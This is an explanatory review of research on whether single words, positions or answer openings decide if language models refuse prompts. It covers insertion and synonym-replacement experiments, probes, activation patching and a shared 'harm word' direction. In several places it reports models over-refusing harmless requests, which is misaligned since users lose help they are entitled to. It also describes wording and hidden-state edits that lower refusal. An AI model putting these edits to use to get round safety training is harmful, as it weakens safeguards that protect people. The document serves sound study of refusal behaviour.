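# Whether a few tokens decide if a language model treats a prompt as harmful

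## What does it mean for a few tokens to decide that a prompt is harmful?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that continue text. They answer most requests and refuse some, because their developers train them on harmful requests paired with refusals. Even after this training, models refuse some harmless questions and answer some harmful ones. Research since 2023 has linked both errors to a single word of the request, a single position in the text that the model processes, and the opening words of the reply. It is hard to say how much of a model's decision depends on so little text, partly because people mean different things when they say that it does.

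A standard example from *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, compares "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running computer program, with "kill a person". A model that refuses to help with either has probably reacted to "kill". A model that helps with the first and refuses the second is right both times, but that doesn't prove it weighed the whole request. "Python" alone might be enough to mark one request as programming, or "person" enough to mark the other as harmful. Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the 250 harmless prompts in *XSTest* when it ran with its original standing instructions. Röttger and colleagues attributed such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words and phrases.

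The decision could also depend on harmless phrasing rather than on an alarming word or the request's meaning. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used another model to rewrite harmful training requests as harmless ones, keeping much of the wording, including phrases like "Can you help me". They then trained an uncensored version of Llama 3 to refuse the original requests. Before training, it refused 3.6% of the harmless versions. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all the harmless versions, and it still refused 71% when harmless examples carried most of the weight in training. Teaching a model to refuse everything is extreme, so the figures don't carry over to commercial assistants, but the mechanism could.

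### From the words to the answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and at each layer it computes one vector per token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This vector is the token's hidden state, or activation. Each layer adds to the vector from the layer below. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, write the step for token $i$ at layer $\ell$ as

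$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a$ is the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and $m$ is the output of a small network that processes each position separately. Through attention, a token's hidden state can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones.

If each word and the question mark count as one token, the Python question has eight tokens and shares the first five, "How do I kill a", with the question about killing a person. The hidden states at those five positions are therefore identical in both prompts at every layer, so the state at "kill" can't be used to distinguish the two questions. The prompts first differ at "Python" and "person", and the question mark, as the last token of the instruction, is the first position from which attention reaches the complete request.

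Chat software wraps every message in a chat template, a set of fixed marker tokens that show where the user's message begins and ends and where the answer starts. The markers between the instruction and the answer are the same for every prompt, so if their hidden states differ between two prompts, attention must have carried that difference over from the instruction. The model uses the hidden state at the last marker to compute a probability for every token it could write first. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that hidden states at the last token of the instruction grouped prompts by whether they were harmful, while those at the last marker grouped them by whether the model went on to refuse.

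The first token of the answer usually shows whether the model will refuse. *SDialog* (2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B Instruct, the token "I" (as in "I can't help with that") had a probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", with a probability of only 0.26. Helpful answers can start in more ways than refusals, which tend to start alike.

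### Three claims that are easy to run together

"A few tokens decide" can mean that a few words of the prompt sway the model's verdict (the word claim). It can also mean that a researcher can read the verdict from the hidden states at a few positions (the position claim), or that the first tokens of the answer, or of the reasoning before it, settle the outcome (the opening claim). The term "safety tokens" is also ambiguous. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses it for words in the answer to which a safety-trained model gives a very different probability from the base model it was trained from. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses it for template markers whose hidden states carry a strong signal of harm, and neither paper uses it for words of the prompt.

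Testing the claim about words requires editing prompts. Harmful requests contain more alarming words, so finding more of these words in refused prompts doesn't show that the words caused the refusals. The experimenter has to change a word while keeping the request the same, make an equivalent edit with a neutral word as a control, and compare how often the model refuses. Because models pick their words partly at random, each prompt has to be run several times. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) drew at least ten answers to every prompt and found that adding one unrelated alarming word to the end raised the refusal rate in all eight models they tested.

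Researchers usually test the position claim with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, here to predict harm or refusal. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes at twenty evenly spaced positions in the prompt. The probes predicted poorly over most of the prompt and improved sharply near the end. Some of that improvement occurs simply because attention runs only backward, so early positions have no access to the rest of the request. A good probe also shows only that the information is present at a position. To show that the model uses it there, researchers have to alter the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. Leong and colleagues did this in several model families and found that the template positions influenced the decision to refuse more than the instruction positions did.

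The test for the opening claim is to hold an opening fixed, let the model continue from it many times and see whether the outcome still varies. Ri and colleagues applied it to reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before their final answer. They cut each trace after its first fifth and drew eight answers from that point, which mostly agreed on whether to refuse. Stock openings in refusals are weaker evidence, because such a phrase might only reflect a decision already present in the model's hidden states. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96% of 330 harmful instructions. The paper's better evidence comes from the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training. That model gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions, but to only between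 2% and 16% when made to start with a refusal phrase, so the opening itself affected the outcome.

The position claim can be true even when the opening claim is false. Ri and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning trace, and it predicted well whether the model would eventually refuse. A probe given only the token's text did little better than guessing. An unsafe prompt also doesn't always lead to an unsafe answer. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, 57% of the prompts were unsafe, compared with 46% of the reasoning traces and 45% of the final answers, and some unsafe traces ended in safe answers.

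### Measuring what one token contributes

We can't say how much "kill" contributed until we specify what it contributed to. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the options for language models: the score of a single output token, the probability of a whole answer, or a summary such as whether the answer was correct. For refusal, we might choose the probability that the first token is "Sorry", or the share of complete answers that decline the request. We also have to choose whether to measure the contribution of a word, part of a word or a whole sentence.

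The most direct way to measure a token's effect is to delete it and run the model again. But deletion damages the prompt. Without "kill", "How do I kill a Python process?" becomes "How do I a Python process?", which is a different request and hardly English, so a change in the answer may reflect the damage. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid this by averaging over every token that could fill the slot, weighted by the probability the model gives it there. Their score for a token is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability given the full prompt to its probability given this average.

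Inserting a word leaves the original text intact, but the model may read the new word as part of the request, in which case the request has changed. When Zhang and colleagues appended highly alarming words to harmless prompts, the model treated the word as something the user had asked about in 98.6% of the resulting refusals. Replacing a word with a synonym keeps the sentence natural, but someone has to judge whether the meaning is still the same, since few words have exact synonyms and a milder word often makes a milder request.

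Gradient attribution estimates a token's influence without editing the prompt, by computing how steeply the output would change with a tiny change in the token's input vector. This slope can be near zero even when the token has had a large effect. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) illustrates this with the function $F(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises $F$ from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero because the function is flat there. Similarly, a prompt with four alarming words may make refusal so nearly certain that no single word appears to matter. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up the slopes between a neutral baseline and the actual input, and for $F$ it recovers the full change of 1. Attention weights take less computation, but *Learning to Attribute with Attention*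 (2025) cites several earlier studies that found them unreliable as explanations.

The remaining method, activation patching, copies a hidden state from one prompt into another. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on a second prompt and replaces the state at one layer and position with the saved one. The change in the output shows the effect of that state. *Refusal mechanisms*, a set of early experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat, used prompts of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", ending in either a harmful or a harmless object. It measured refusal as the model's score for "Sorry" as the first word minus its score for "Sure". Copying one hidden state at a template token from a harmful prompt into a harmless prompt about a pie was enough to make the model refuse, and the refusal still mentioned pies.

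Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching only finds effects of the difference between the two prompts. Both "pie" and "bomb" follow "Tell me how to make a", so the comparison cannot detect any contribution from that phrase, and Xue and colleagues suggest that such phrases can matter. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) prove, for idealised connections inside a network, that patching one place at a time can also miss effects that depend on two places together. However, when they measured this interaction directly in a well-studied circuit of the small model GPT-2, it was slight, about 2.6% of the typical effect in the median run.

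### Counting refusals and errors

A refusal is an answer in which the model says it will not or cannot do what the user asked. Röttger and colleagues also count partial refusals, in which the model declines and then helps anyway. Many studies detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, compared this method with GPT-4's judgement on two models and found discrepancies of 2.4% and 1.2%. Over-refusal is refusal of a harmless request. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The term is used even when the requests are plainly worded and involve no attack.

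Ten invented prompts show how these measures fit together. A probe gives each a score for harm, and the model separately answers or refuses.

| Prompt about | Truly harmful? | Probe's score | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| burgling a house | yes | 0.95 | refuses |
| forging a prescription | yes | 0.90 | refuses |
| stalking a colleague | yes | 0.80 | refuses |
| insurance fraud | yes | 0.60 | refuses |
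| a politely worded scam letter | yes | 0.35 | helps |
| killing a Python process | no | 0.70 | refuses |
| gutting a fish | no | 0.40 | refuses |
| how locks work | no | 0.20 | helps |
| a birthday poem | no | 0.10 | helps |
| the capital of Peru | no | 0.05 | helps |

The model refuses two of five harmless prompts, an over-refusal rate of 40%, and helps with one of five harmful ones, an attack success rate of 20%. If the probe flags every prompt that scores above 0.5, it misses the scam letter and wrongly flags the Python question, so its false-negative and false-positive rates are both 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches the scam letter but also flags the fish prompt, which doubles the false-positive rate to 40%.

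The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. The harmful prompt scores higher in 22 of the table's 25 harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The first-token probes of Ri and colleagues had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.95 for predicting refusal.

A probe with a respectable AUC can still be useless as an alarm when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose ten prompts in ten thousand are harmful. If the probe misses 20% of harmful prompts and flags 20% of harmless ones, it catches eight harmful prompts and raises 1,998 false alarms.

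### The datasets

Experimenters usually set a collection of harmful requests against a collection of harmless ones, and the two then differ in phrasing, topic and length as well as in harm. Leong and colleagues matched each pair for length, which removes one of those differences. These collections recur:

- AdvBench: short, bluntly worded harmful instructions.
- HarmBench: harmful requests across many categories, for comparing attacks and defences.
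- StrongReject: harmful questions, with a scoring rule for how much real help an answer gives.
- Alpaca: everyday instructions that a language model generated; a cleaned version leaves out those likely to trigger refusals.
- Dolly: everyday instructions and answers that employees of the software company Databricks wrote.
- XSTest: 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 200 harmful counterparts, all written by hand; by 2024, according to Cui and colleagues, Llama 3 70B answered nearly all the harmless ones properly.
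- OR-Bench: 80,000 prompts that a language model rewrote from harmful ones until they were harmless, with about 1,000 especially hard ones and 600 harmful ones for contrast. Cui and colleagues estimate that under 2% of the supposedly harmless prompts are in fact harmful. The share is probably higher in the hard set, because they chose it from prompts that several leading models refuse.

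## How much can a single word change whether a model refuses?

In the eight open models that Zhang and colleagues tested, adding an unrelated alarming word to the end of a prompt raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing one word of a harmless prompt with a synonym lowered the rate by 3 to 28 points. Five of the models are from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family and have 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The other three, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, Google's Gemma 4 E2B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, are all small.

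A separate language model judged whether each answer contained a refusal. An answer that refused and then helped anyway counted as a refusal, so in some of these cases the user may still have received most of the help they wanted.

### Inserting a word

For the insertion test, Zhang and colleagues started with 1,353 harmful prompts. They kept the 321 that Qwen3.5-4B, the model they used to develop their methods, refused at most 80% of the time. The model refused these 39% of the time on average. They then added one harm word to each prompt, such as "bomb" or "hack", that names something dangerous or illegal, and changed nothing else. Refusal rose by 32 percentage points when the word was at the start, 18 in the middle and 30 at the end.

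The comparison of the eight models uses 130 of these prompts, each of which every model had answered at least a fifth of the time in earlier runs. All figures below are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Refusal without the word | Rise, word at start | Rise, word in middle | Rise, word at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22 | 21 | 12 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 37 | 21 | 37 |
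| Qwen3.5-9B | 17 | 34 | 21 | 46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22 | 37 | 21 | 49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 10 | 8 | 29 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 4 | 9 | 7 | 18 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 | 7 | 4 | 11 |

Only the smallest Qwen model's rises at the start and in the middle are small enough to be due to chance. The larger Qwen models were no less sensitive than the smaller ones, and the 27-billion-parameter model had the largest rise of all.

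The models may have taken the appended word as intentional. When the researchers showed Qwen3.5-4B each prompt in a separate chat and asked which word someone had inserted by accident, it named a word at the end with high confidence for 267 of the 321 prompts. Refusal still rose by 33 points on those prompts. But when a model answers a prompt, it tends to treat the appended word as part of the request, so in that sense the insertion does change the request. A person might also hesitate before replying to a letter that ended in "bomb".

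The 10-to-49-point range compares prompts containing a harm word with the same prompts without an extra word, so the addition of any stray word could explain the increase in refusals. A smaller experiment on Qwen3.5-4B rules this out. Zhang and colleagues appended ten extremely alarming words, mostly sexual terms and slurs, to 20 harmless prompts that the model almost never refused. The model then refused between 26% and 58% of the time, depending on the word. With neutral words of matching length, it refused at most 2% of the time, except for one word that reached 9%. The average difference was 37 points.

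### Replacing a word

Replacing a word avoids the problem of the stray word, because the new word has the same role in the sentence as the old one. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts from the hard set of OR-Bench that a given model refused. They deleted words one at a time and measured the effect on the model's hidden states to find the word that seemed to contribute most to the refusal. Another language model then wrote a synonym with no association with harm, and all eight models answered the same rewritten prompts.

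The refusal rate fell by 28 points in Qwen3.5-4B, by 22 points in both larger Qwen models and by 3 points in Llama, which had refused only 33 of the prompts before the edit. As a control, the researchers replaced a word that had little effect on the hidden states, and the refusal rate changed by at most 2 points. This control matters because they had chosen the prompts for being refused. Some of those refusals happened by chance, so a second run would lower the rate a little even without an edit.

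The main weakness of this evidence is that some of the synonyms may have changed the request. Two language models that had no part in writing them, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, compared each edited prompt with its original. GPT-6 Luna accepted 61% of the replacements as the same request, and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 79%. Both accepted more than 80% of the control replacements. On the pairs that both accepted, replacing the word lowered refusal by 2 to 16 points, so some of the larger drops probably came from milder requests rather than milder wording. That range is the safer estimate, although no human has checked the pairs.

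In 57 prompts, the deletion procedure picked out a phrase, such as "what steps", instead of a single word. Deleting the phrase lowered refusal by 4 to 50 points. The two judges thought only about a tenth of the shortened prompts still made the same request, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of wording alone. It is consistent with Xue and colleagues' suggestion that models can learn to refuse ordinary phrasing. Wording also affects how often models refuse harmful prompts.

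### Finding what harm words have in common

Appending "bomb" to a prompt changes the model's hidden states because the prompt gets longer, the word has its own meaning, and that meaning combines with the prompt's topic. Zhang and colleagues used a method they call crossed differencing to isolate the part of the change that harm words share across different words and prompts.

They took 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words. Each pair matched a harm word with a neutral word of the same length, such as "bomb" with "garden" or "illegal" with "compass". They appended every word to every prompt and recorded the hidden state at a late layer, at the last two template tokens before the answer. For prompt $p$ and word pair $w$, they subtracted the state with the neutral word from the state with the harm word:

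$$D_{pw} = h_{pw}^{\text{harm}} - h_{pw}^{\text{neutral}}$$

Both versions contain the same prompt and one extra word, so the subtraction removes whatever the prompt contributes by itself and the effect of adding a word at all. The remaining shift $D$ still varies from prompt to prompt and from word to word, and the researchers split it into four parts:

$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average shift over all prompts and word pairs. $A_p$ is the average shift for prompt $p$ minus $\mu$, and $B_w$ is the average shift for word pair $w$ minus $\mu$. $I_{pw}$ is the remainder, which is specific to word pair $w$ in prompt $p$.

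Suppose that a hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands, and that there were two prompts and two word pairs. If Prompt 1 gives the state (7, 6) with "bomb" and (5, 1) with "garden", the shift is (2, 5). With invented numbers for the other combinations, the table might look like this:

| | bomb minus garden | illegal minus compass | Average for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (2, 5) | (6, −5) | (4, 0) |
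| Prompt 2 | (4, 3) | (12, −3) | (8, 0) |
| Average for the word pair | (3, 4) | (9, −4) | (6, 0) |

The overall average is $\mu = (6, 0)$. Prompt 2 averages (8, 0), so its $A$ is (2, 0). The pair "illegal" and "compass" averages (9, −4), so its $B$ is (3, −4). Adding these three parts gives (11, −4) for "illegal" in Prompt 2. The actual shift is (12, −3), which leaves (1, 1) for $I$.

The second number goes up with "bomb" and down with "illegal", so it cancels in the average. The first goes up in all four cells, so $\mu$ points entirely along it. With 24 word pairs and 96 prompts, an effect specific to one word or prompt has little influence on $\mu$, while an effect common to all of them stays at full size.

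If the words had pushed the hidden state in unrelated directions, the average shift $\mu$ would have been close to zero. In Qwen3.5-4B, $\mu$ accounted for 30% of the squared length of the shifts, twice as much as the differences between words (15%). Differences between prompts accounted for 32%, leaving a remainder of 23%. The average shifts for 21 of the 24 words each pointed in a similar direction to $\mu$, with a cosine of at least 0.82 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effects on refusal.

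In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found a direction that controls refusal in 13 open models. They built it from different kinds of request, while crossed differencing uses matched words.

### Testing the direction

A direction calculated from certain words and prompts might describe only those words and prompts. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues divided both into four groups and tested each word-prompt combination with a direction calculated without that word or that prompt. In 95% of these cases, the harm word still moved the hidden state in the expected direction.

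The size of the movement also correlated with the change in refusal. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.65 after the researchers removed the average effects of each prompt and each word. They then calculated a separate direction for each of the eight models and tested it on 136 more insertions with new prompts and words. The correlations ranged from 0.32 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.77 in Qwen3.5-9B. In each model, at most three of 1,000 random directions did as well. A correlation of 0.32 is modest, so in some models the direction leaves most of the variation between prompts unexplained.

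To test whether the shift causes refusals, the researchers edited the hidden states without changing the text. They added a multiple of $\mu$ once, at the last two tokens before the answer, as the model read the prompt. Adding 1.5 times $\mu$ to prompts without an inserted word raised the refusal rate by 4 points in Llama and by up to 39 points in the other models. Adding half as much had a smaller effect.

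Random directions of the same length changed refusal by at most 2 points. That comparison could be unfair, because a model may be insensitive to most random directions. So the researchers lengthened the random directions by a factor of 1.7 to 4.7, until they disturbed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts as much as $\mu$ did. In all eight models, the lengthened directions still changed refusal less than the model's own direction did.

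In Qwen3.5-4B, nearly all of the effect came from the last token before the answer. A small dose there changed refusal by 7 points, compared with about 1 point at the token before it.

The researchers also tried a range of doses on 1,319 harmless prompts from the hard set of OR-Bench, of which Qwen3.5-4B refused 88.6% without any edit:

| Multiple of μ added | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|
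| +1.5 | +6.2 |
| +1 | +5.3 |
| +0.5 | +2.4 |
| −0.5 | −2.9 |
| −3 | −21.5 |

The changes grow with the size of the edit, whether the effect is added or subtracted, and the edits did not make the model noticeably worse at following instructions or at arithmetic. But after subtracting three times the average effect of a harm word, the model still refused about two thirds of these harmless prompts. So most of this over-refusal probably doesn't come from the shared effect of harm words, at least not in a form that an edit at these two tokens can remove.

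### A score for every word

Zhang and colleagues could score any word by appending it to a prompt and measuring how far it moved the hidden state along the direction. They scored 71,583 words for Qwen3.5-4B: every word of at least three letters that the model reads as one token, and most of the remaining words among the 50,000 most common in English. Each score is an average over 48 harmless prompts that the model refuses. The scores are stable, since rankings from separate halves of the prompts had a correlation of 0.95.

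Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes have the highest scores. The weapon and hacking words from the insertion test also score high, but below these. Words at the low end of the scores lower refusal. Ten of these words, appended to 96 harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse, lowered refusal by 30 points compared with neutral words. The researchers had also hand-picked 24 words of six kinds that they expected to reassure the model, including words about education and about having permission. None of the six kinds measurably lowered refusal, and words about containment raised it by 7.5 points.

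The scores are based on the hidden state, not on measured refusals, so the researchers tested whether they predict refusal. They chose 40 words from across the table and appended them to new prompts that the model refused about half the time. In Qwen3.5-4B, the words' scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with their effects on refusal, and words from the top 1% of the table raised refusal by 37 points. In the other models, each with its own table, the correlation ranged from 0.54 in Llama to 0.96 in the smallest Qwen model. Refusal differed by 32 to 71 points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring words.

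The scores depend heavily on which prompts the researchers used to measure them. They built another table from 40 longer harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, and its ranking had a correlation of only 0.32 with the original. Several ordinary harm words moved a long way down:

| Word | Percentile, harmless prompts the model refuses | Percentile, harmless prompts it answers |
|---|---|---|
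| hack | 99 | 49 |
| gun | 98 | 65 |
| meth | 98 | 42 |
| bomb | 97 | 70 |
| shoot | 91 | 25 |

"Shoot" moves the hidden state further towards refusal than 90% of words do when it comes at the end of a prompt the model already treats as suspicious. At the end of a plainly harmless prompt, it has a smaller effect on the hidden state than most words, so it probably has little effect on refusal there. The table built from answered prompts was also worse at predicting refusal, with a correlation of 0.55 on the same 40 words. For example, it gave high scores to "proteins" and "phytoplankton", which left refusal unchanged.

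The tables also differ between models. Their correlations with the Qwen3.5-4B table range from 0.36 for Phi to 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B, but 60 words are in the top 1% for all eight models, far more than expected by chance. It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is real. The researchers used only eight prompts for the other seven models, which makes the scores noisier. They also chose the eight prompts whose rankings best matched the Qwen3.5-4B table, which may make the models look more alike.

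Zhang and colleagues also used the tables to choose which word to replace in refused harmless prompts. Replacing the highest-scoring word with its lowest-scoring synonym lowered refusal by 5 to 29 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for a control word. A random synonym from the same candidates lowered it by 4 to 24 points, so most of the benefit came from removing the high-scoring word. The two judges accepted fewer of these edits as the same request, only 33% and 53%. For the edits that both judges accepted, refusal still fell by 5 to 20 points.

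The difference in score between a word and its synonym barely predicted how much the replacement would reduce refusal in a particular prompt. The shift that the replacement caused in that prompt predicted it much better, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.80. So a word's effect depends on its context. Context also mattered in XSTest, where "kill" was the most influential word in both the harmless prompts and their harmful counterparts, yet the hidden states of the two groups lay far apart along the direction, with AUCs between 0.94 and 0.998. Even a direction built from single words therefore reflects the context in which they appear.

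### Where the effect arises

Greater attention to alarming words does not explain the effect in Qwen3.5-4B, the only model in which Zhang and colleagues traced the mechanism. The final positions attended no more to a harm word than to its neutral partner, and reading the word directly through attention accounted for only 1% of the shift along the direction.

Most of the shift (73%) comes from the small networks that process each position separately, the term $m$ in the equation for a layer's output. Nearly all of that contribution comes from layer 18 onward, out of 32 layers. Another 24% comes from Gated DeltaNet, which carries a running summary of the text forward and replaces ordinary attention in most of Qwen3.5-4B's layers. Ordinary attention contributes the remaining 3%.

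Information about the word must still travel to the end of the prompt, because the small networks can't look at other positions. It seems to travel in a different form from the one it takes there. A simple regression on the vector that represents the word before the first layer predicts the word's score with a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.46 for a regression on its length and frequency. But the position of the word's own hidden state along the direction barely predicts the score. At the word itself, 70% to 88% of the difference between a harm word and a neutral word is specific to that word, and this part barely predicts refusal. The part common to all harm words becomes the larger one only at the end of the prompt, from layer 12 onward. The late layers apparently convert many different facts about words into one common shift just before the answer begins.

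*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests that safety training can create this sensitivity, a possibility Zhang and colleagues did not test. In that paper, adding refusal statements to the training answers for one keyword made a model less willing to answer harmless prompts containing that keyword.

### How far the result reaches

The choice of prompts favoured large effects. A word can't raise the refusal rate of a prompt the model always refuses, or lower the rate of one it always answers. The insertion test used prompts models often answered, the replacement test used prompts they refused, and the test of 40 words used prompts they refused about half the time. None of these is a sample of what people normally ask, so the figures show how much a word can matter when the decision could go either way, but not how often a word decides the outcome in ordinary use.

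The harmful prompts were also unusual because Zhang and colleagues had filtered a large collection to keep the ones that a simple word-counting classifier was least able to distinguish from harmless prompts. These prompts probably contained fewer obviously alarming words than most harmful requests do, so adding one may have had a larger effect than usual.

All the prompts were in English, and the researchers switched thinking off in the Qwen models, so every answer began right after the prompt. Many current models reason before they answer, which could help them detect a word that is out of place. The researchers tested no closed models, although they point out that anyone could run the insertion and replacement tests on one by sampling its answers, since only the scores need access to hidden states.

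No comparable study repeats these tests on a leading model. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating the insertion test. It appended single words, from "please" to strong profanity, to 900 science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Refusals stayed below 2.2% in all seven models, which included the closed models GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the models could write only one token, which left hardly any room to refuse, and profanity is not the same as a word for a crime. The study is more useful as a warning about controls, because neutral words such as "banana" lowered every model's accuracy, often by more than mild insults did.

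There is some evidence from real use of larger models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. The students used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. This comparison is between different prompts, so the ones with alarming words may also have asked for riskier things.

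Campbell and colleagues concluded that the models were not simply matching keywords, because security words and claims of authorisation together predicted refusal poorly (AUC 0.57), while a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning predicted it better (AUC 0.83). The low figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about one prompt in twenty contained a security word. The presence of a word can't help rank the prompts that lack it, however strongly it affects refusal in the rest.

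They also rewrote prompts in which students had said they were authorised to do the task. Without that statement, refusal on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, though running refused prompts a second time may account for part of the fall. This is an actual edit on larger models, but it removes a whole statement instead of a single word.

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) compared paraphrases of about 2,000 harmless prompts and found that models accepted some versions and refused others that were close in meaning. Refusal rates across the whole collection ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62% for Llama 2 13B. The study can't isolate the effect of a single word, because a paraphrase can change many words at once and the automatic check for similar meaning was fairly loose.

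The only result for a leading model of late 2026 concerns word order, not word choice. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to choose between a sure option and a gamble. In a task about autonomy, 89% of the calls ended in a refusal when the gamble came first, and 1% when the sure option came first. Two other recent Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, refused none of the calls. The refusals came from a safety filter that gives no reasons, so the filter may be the cause rather than the model's own reading of the prompt.

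## Does refusal follow the harm in a request or its alarming words?

Harmful requests usually contain more alarming words than harmless ones, so a model that judged harm and a model that only matched keywords would refuse many of the same prompts. To tell them apart, researchers need harmful requests in mild language and harmless requests in alarming language. Crossing harm with wording gives four kinds of prompt:

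| | With an alarming word | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | how to kill a person | a politely worded scam letter |
| Harmless | how to kill a Python process | a birthday poem |

A model that responded only to alarming words would refuse both requests in the left column and answer both in the right. A model that responded only to harm would refuse both in the top row and answer both in the bottom. Real models respond to both, so the experimenter compares how much refusal changes between rows with how much it changes between columns.

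The answer depends partly on which prompts a study uses. Harm will seem to matter much more if the harmful requests are about bombs and the harmless ones about birthdays than if all the requests are borderline. Similarly, wording will seem to matter more if the prompts contain slurs than if they contain mildly alarming words.

The pairs in XSTest fill only the left column. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 harmless prompts for each of ten types, then changed each as little as possible to make a harmful counterpart. In the Python pair, both prompts contain the alarming word, but only one is harmful. Such pairs can't show how much the word adds to the chance of refusal, because they include no version without it.

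The results by question type suggest that alarming words were not the only cause of over-refusal, even in 2023. Llama 2 70B fully refused 96% of the questions that put something violent or illegal in a safe context, such as building a weapon in the video game Minecraft. It usually recognised the context. Asked about killing someone in the game Call of Duty, for example, it declined to help "whether in a video game or in real life", which looks more like an overly broad idea of harm than a reaction to the word "kill". GPT-4 answered nearly all the questions with violent words, and most of its refusals concerned private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Without its standing instructions, Llama 2's rate of full refusal fell from 38% to 14%.

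### Over-refusal in 2026

By 2026, leading models answered almost every harmless prompt in XSTest. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six commercial models on several public collections in August and counted a refusal only when two judge models from other companies agreed on it. The figures are percentages of prompts refused:

| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench hard set (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | StrongReject (harmful) |
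|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

A rate of 0.4% on XSTest is one prompt out of 250. The collection has been public since 2023, and developers may have trained their models on it or on similar prompts, so a good score doesn't prove that alarming words no longer cause refusals.

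The models still refuse many prompts in the hard set of OR-Bench and in FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. Alarming words may not explain all of these refusals, because some prompts in the hard set are probably harmful after all.

The table also leaves out requests that a separate safety filter stopped. For Claude Opus 5, the filter blocked another 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. In total, about 24% of the prompts failed, almost three quarters of them because of the filter.

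Over-refusal can be far higher in a single subject. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 91.7% of runs on 12 benign prompts about biological research, with five runs per prompt. Biology prompts share both a subject and a vocabulary, and the result doesn't distinguish which led to the refusals.

### Comparing the two effects

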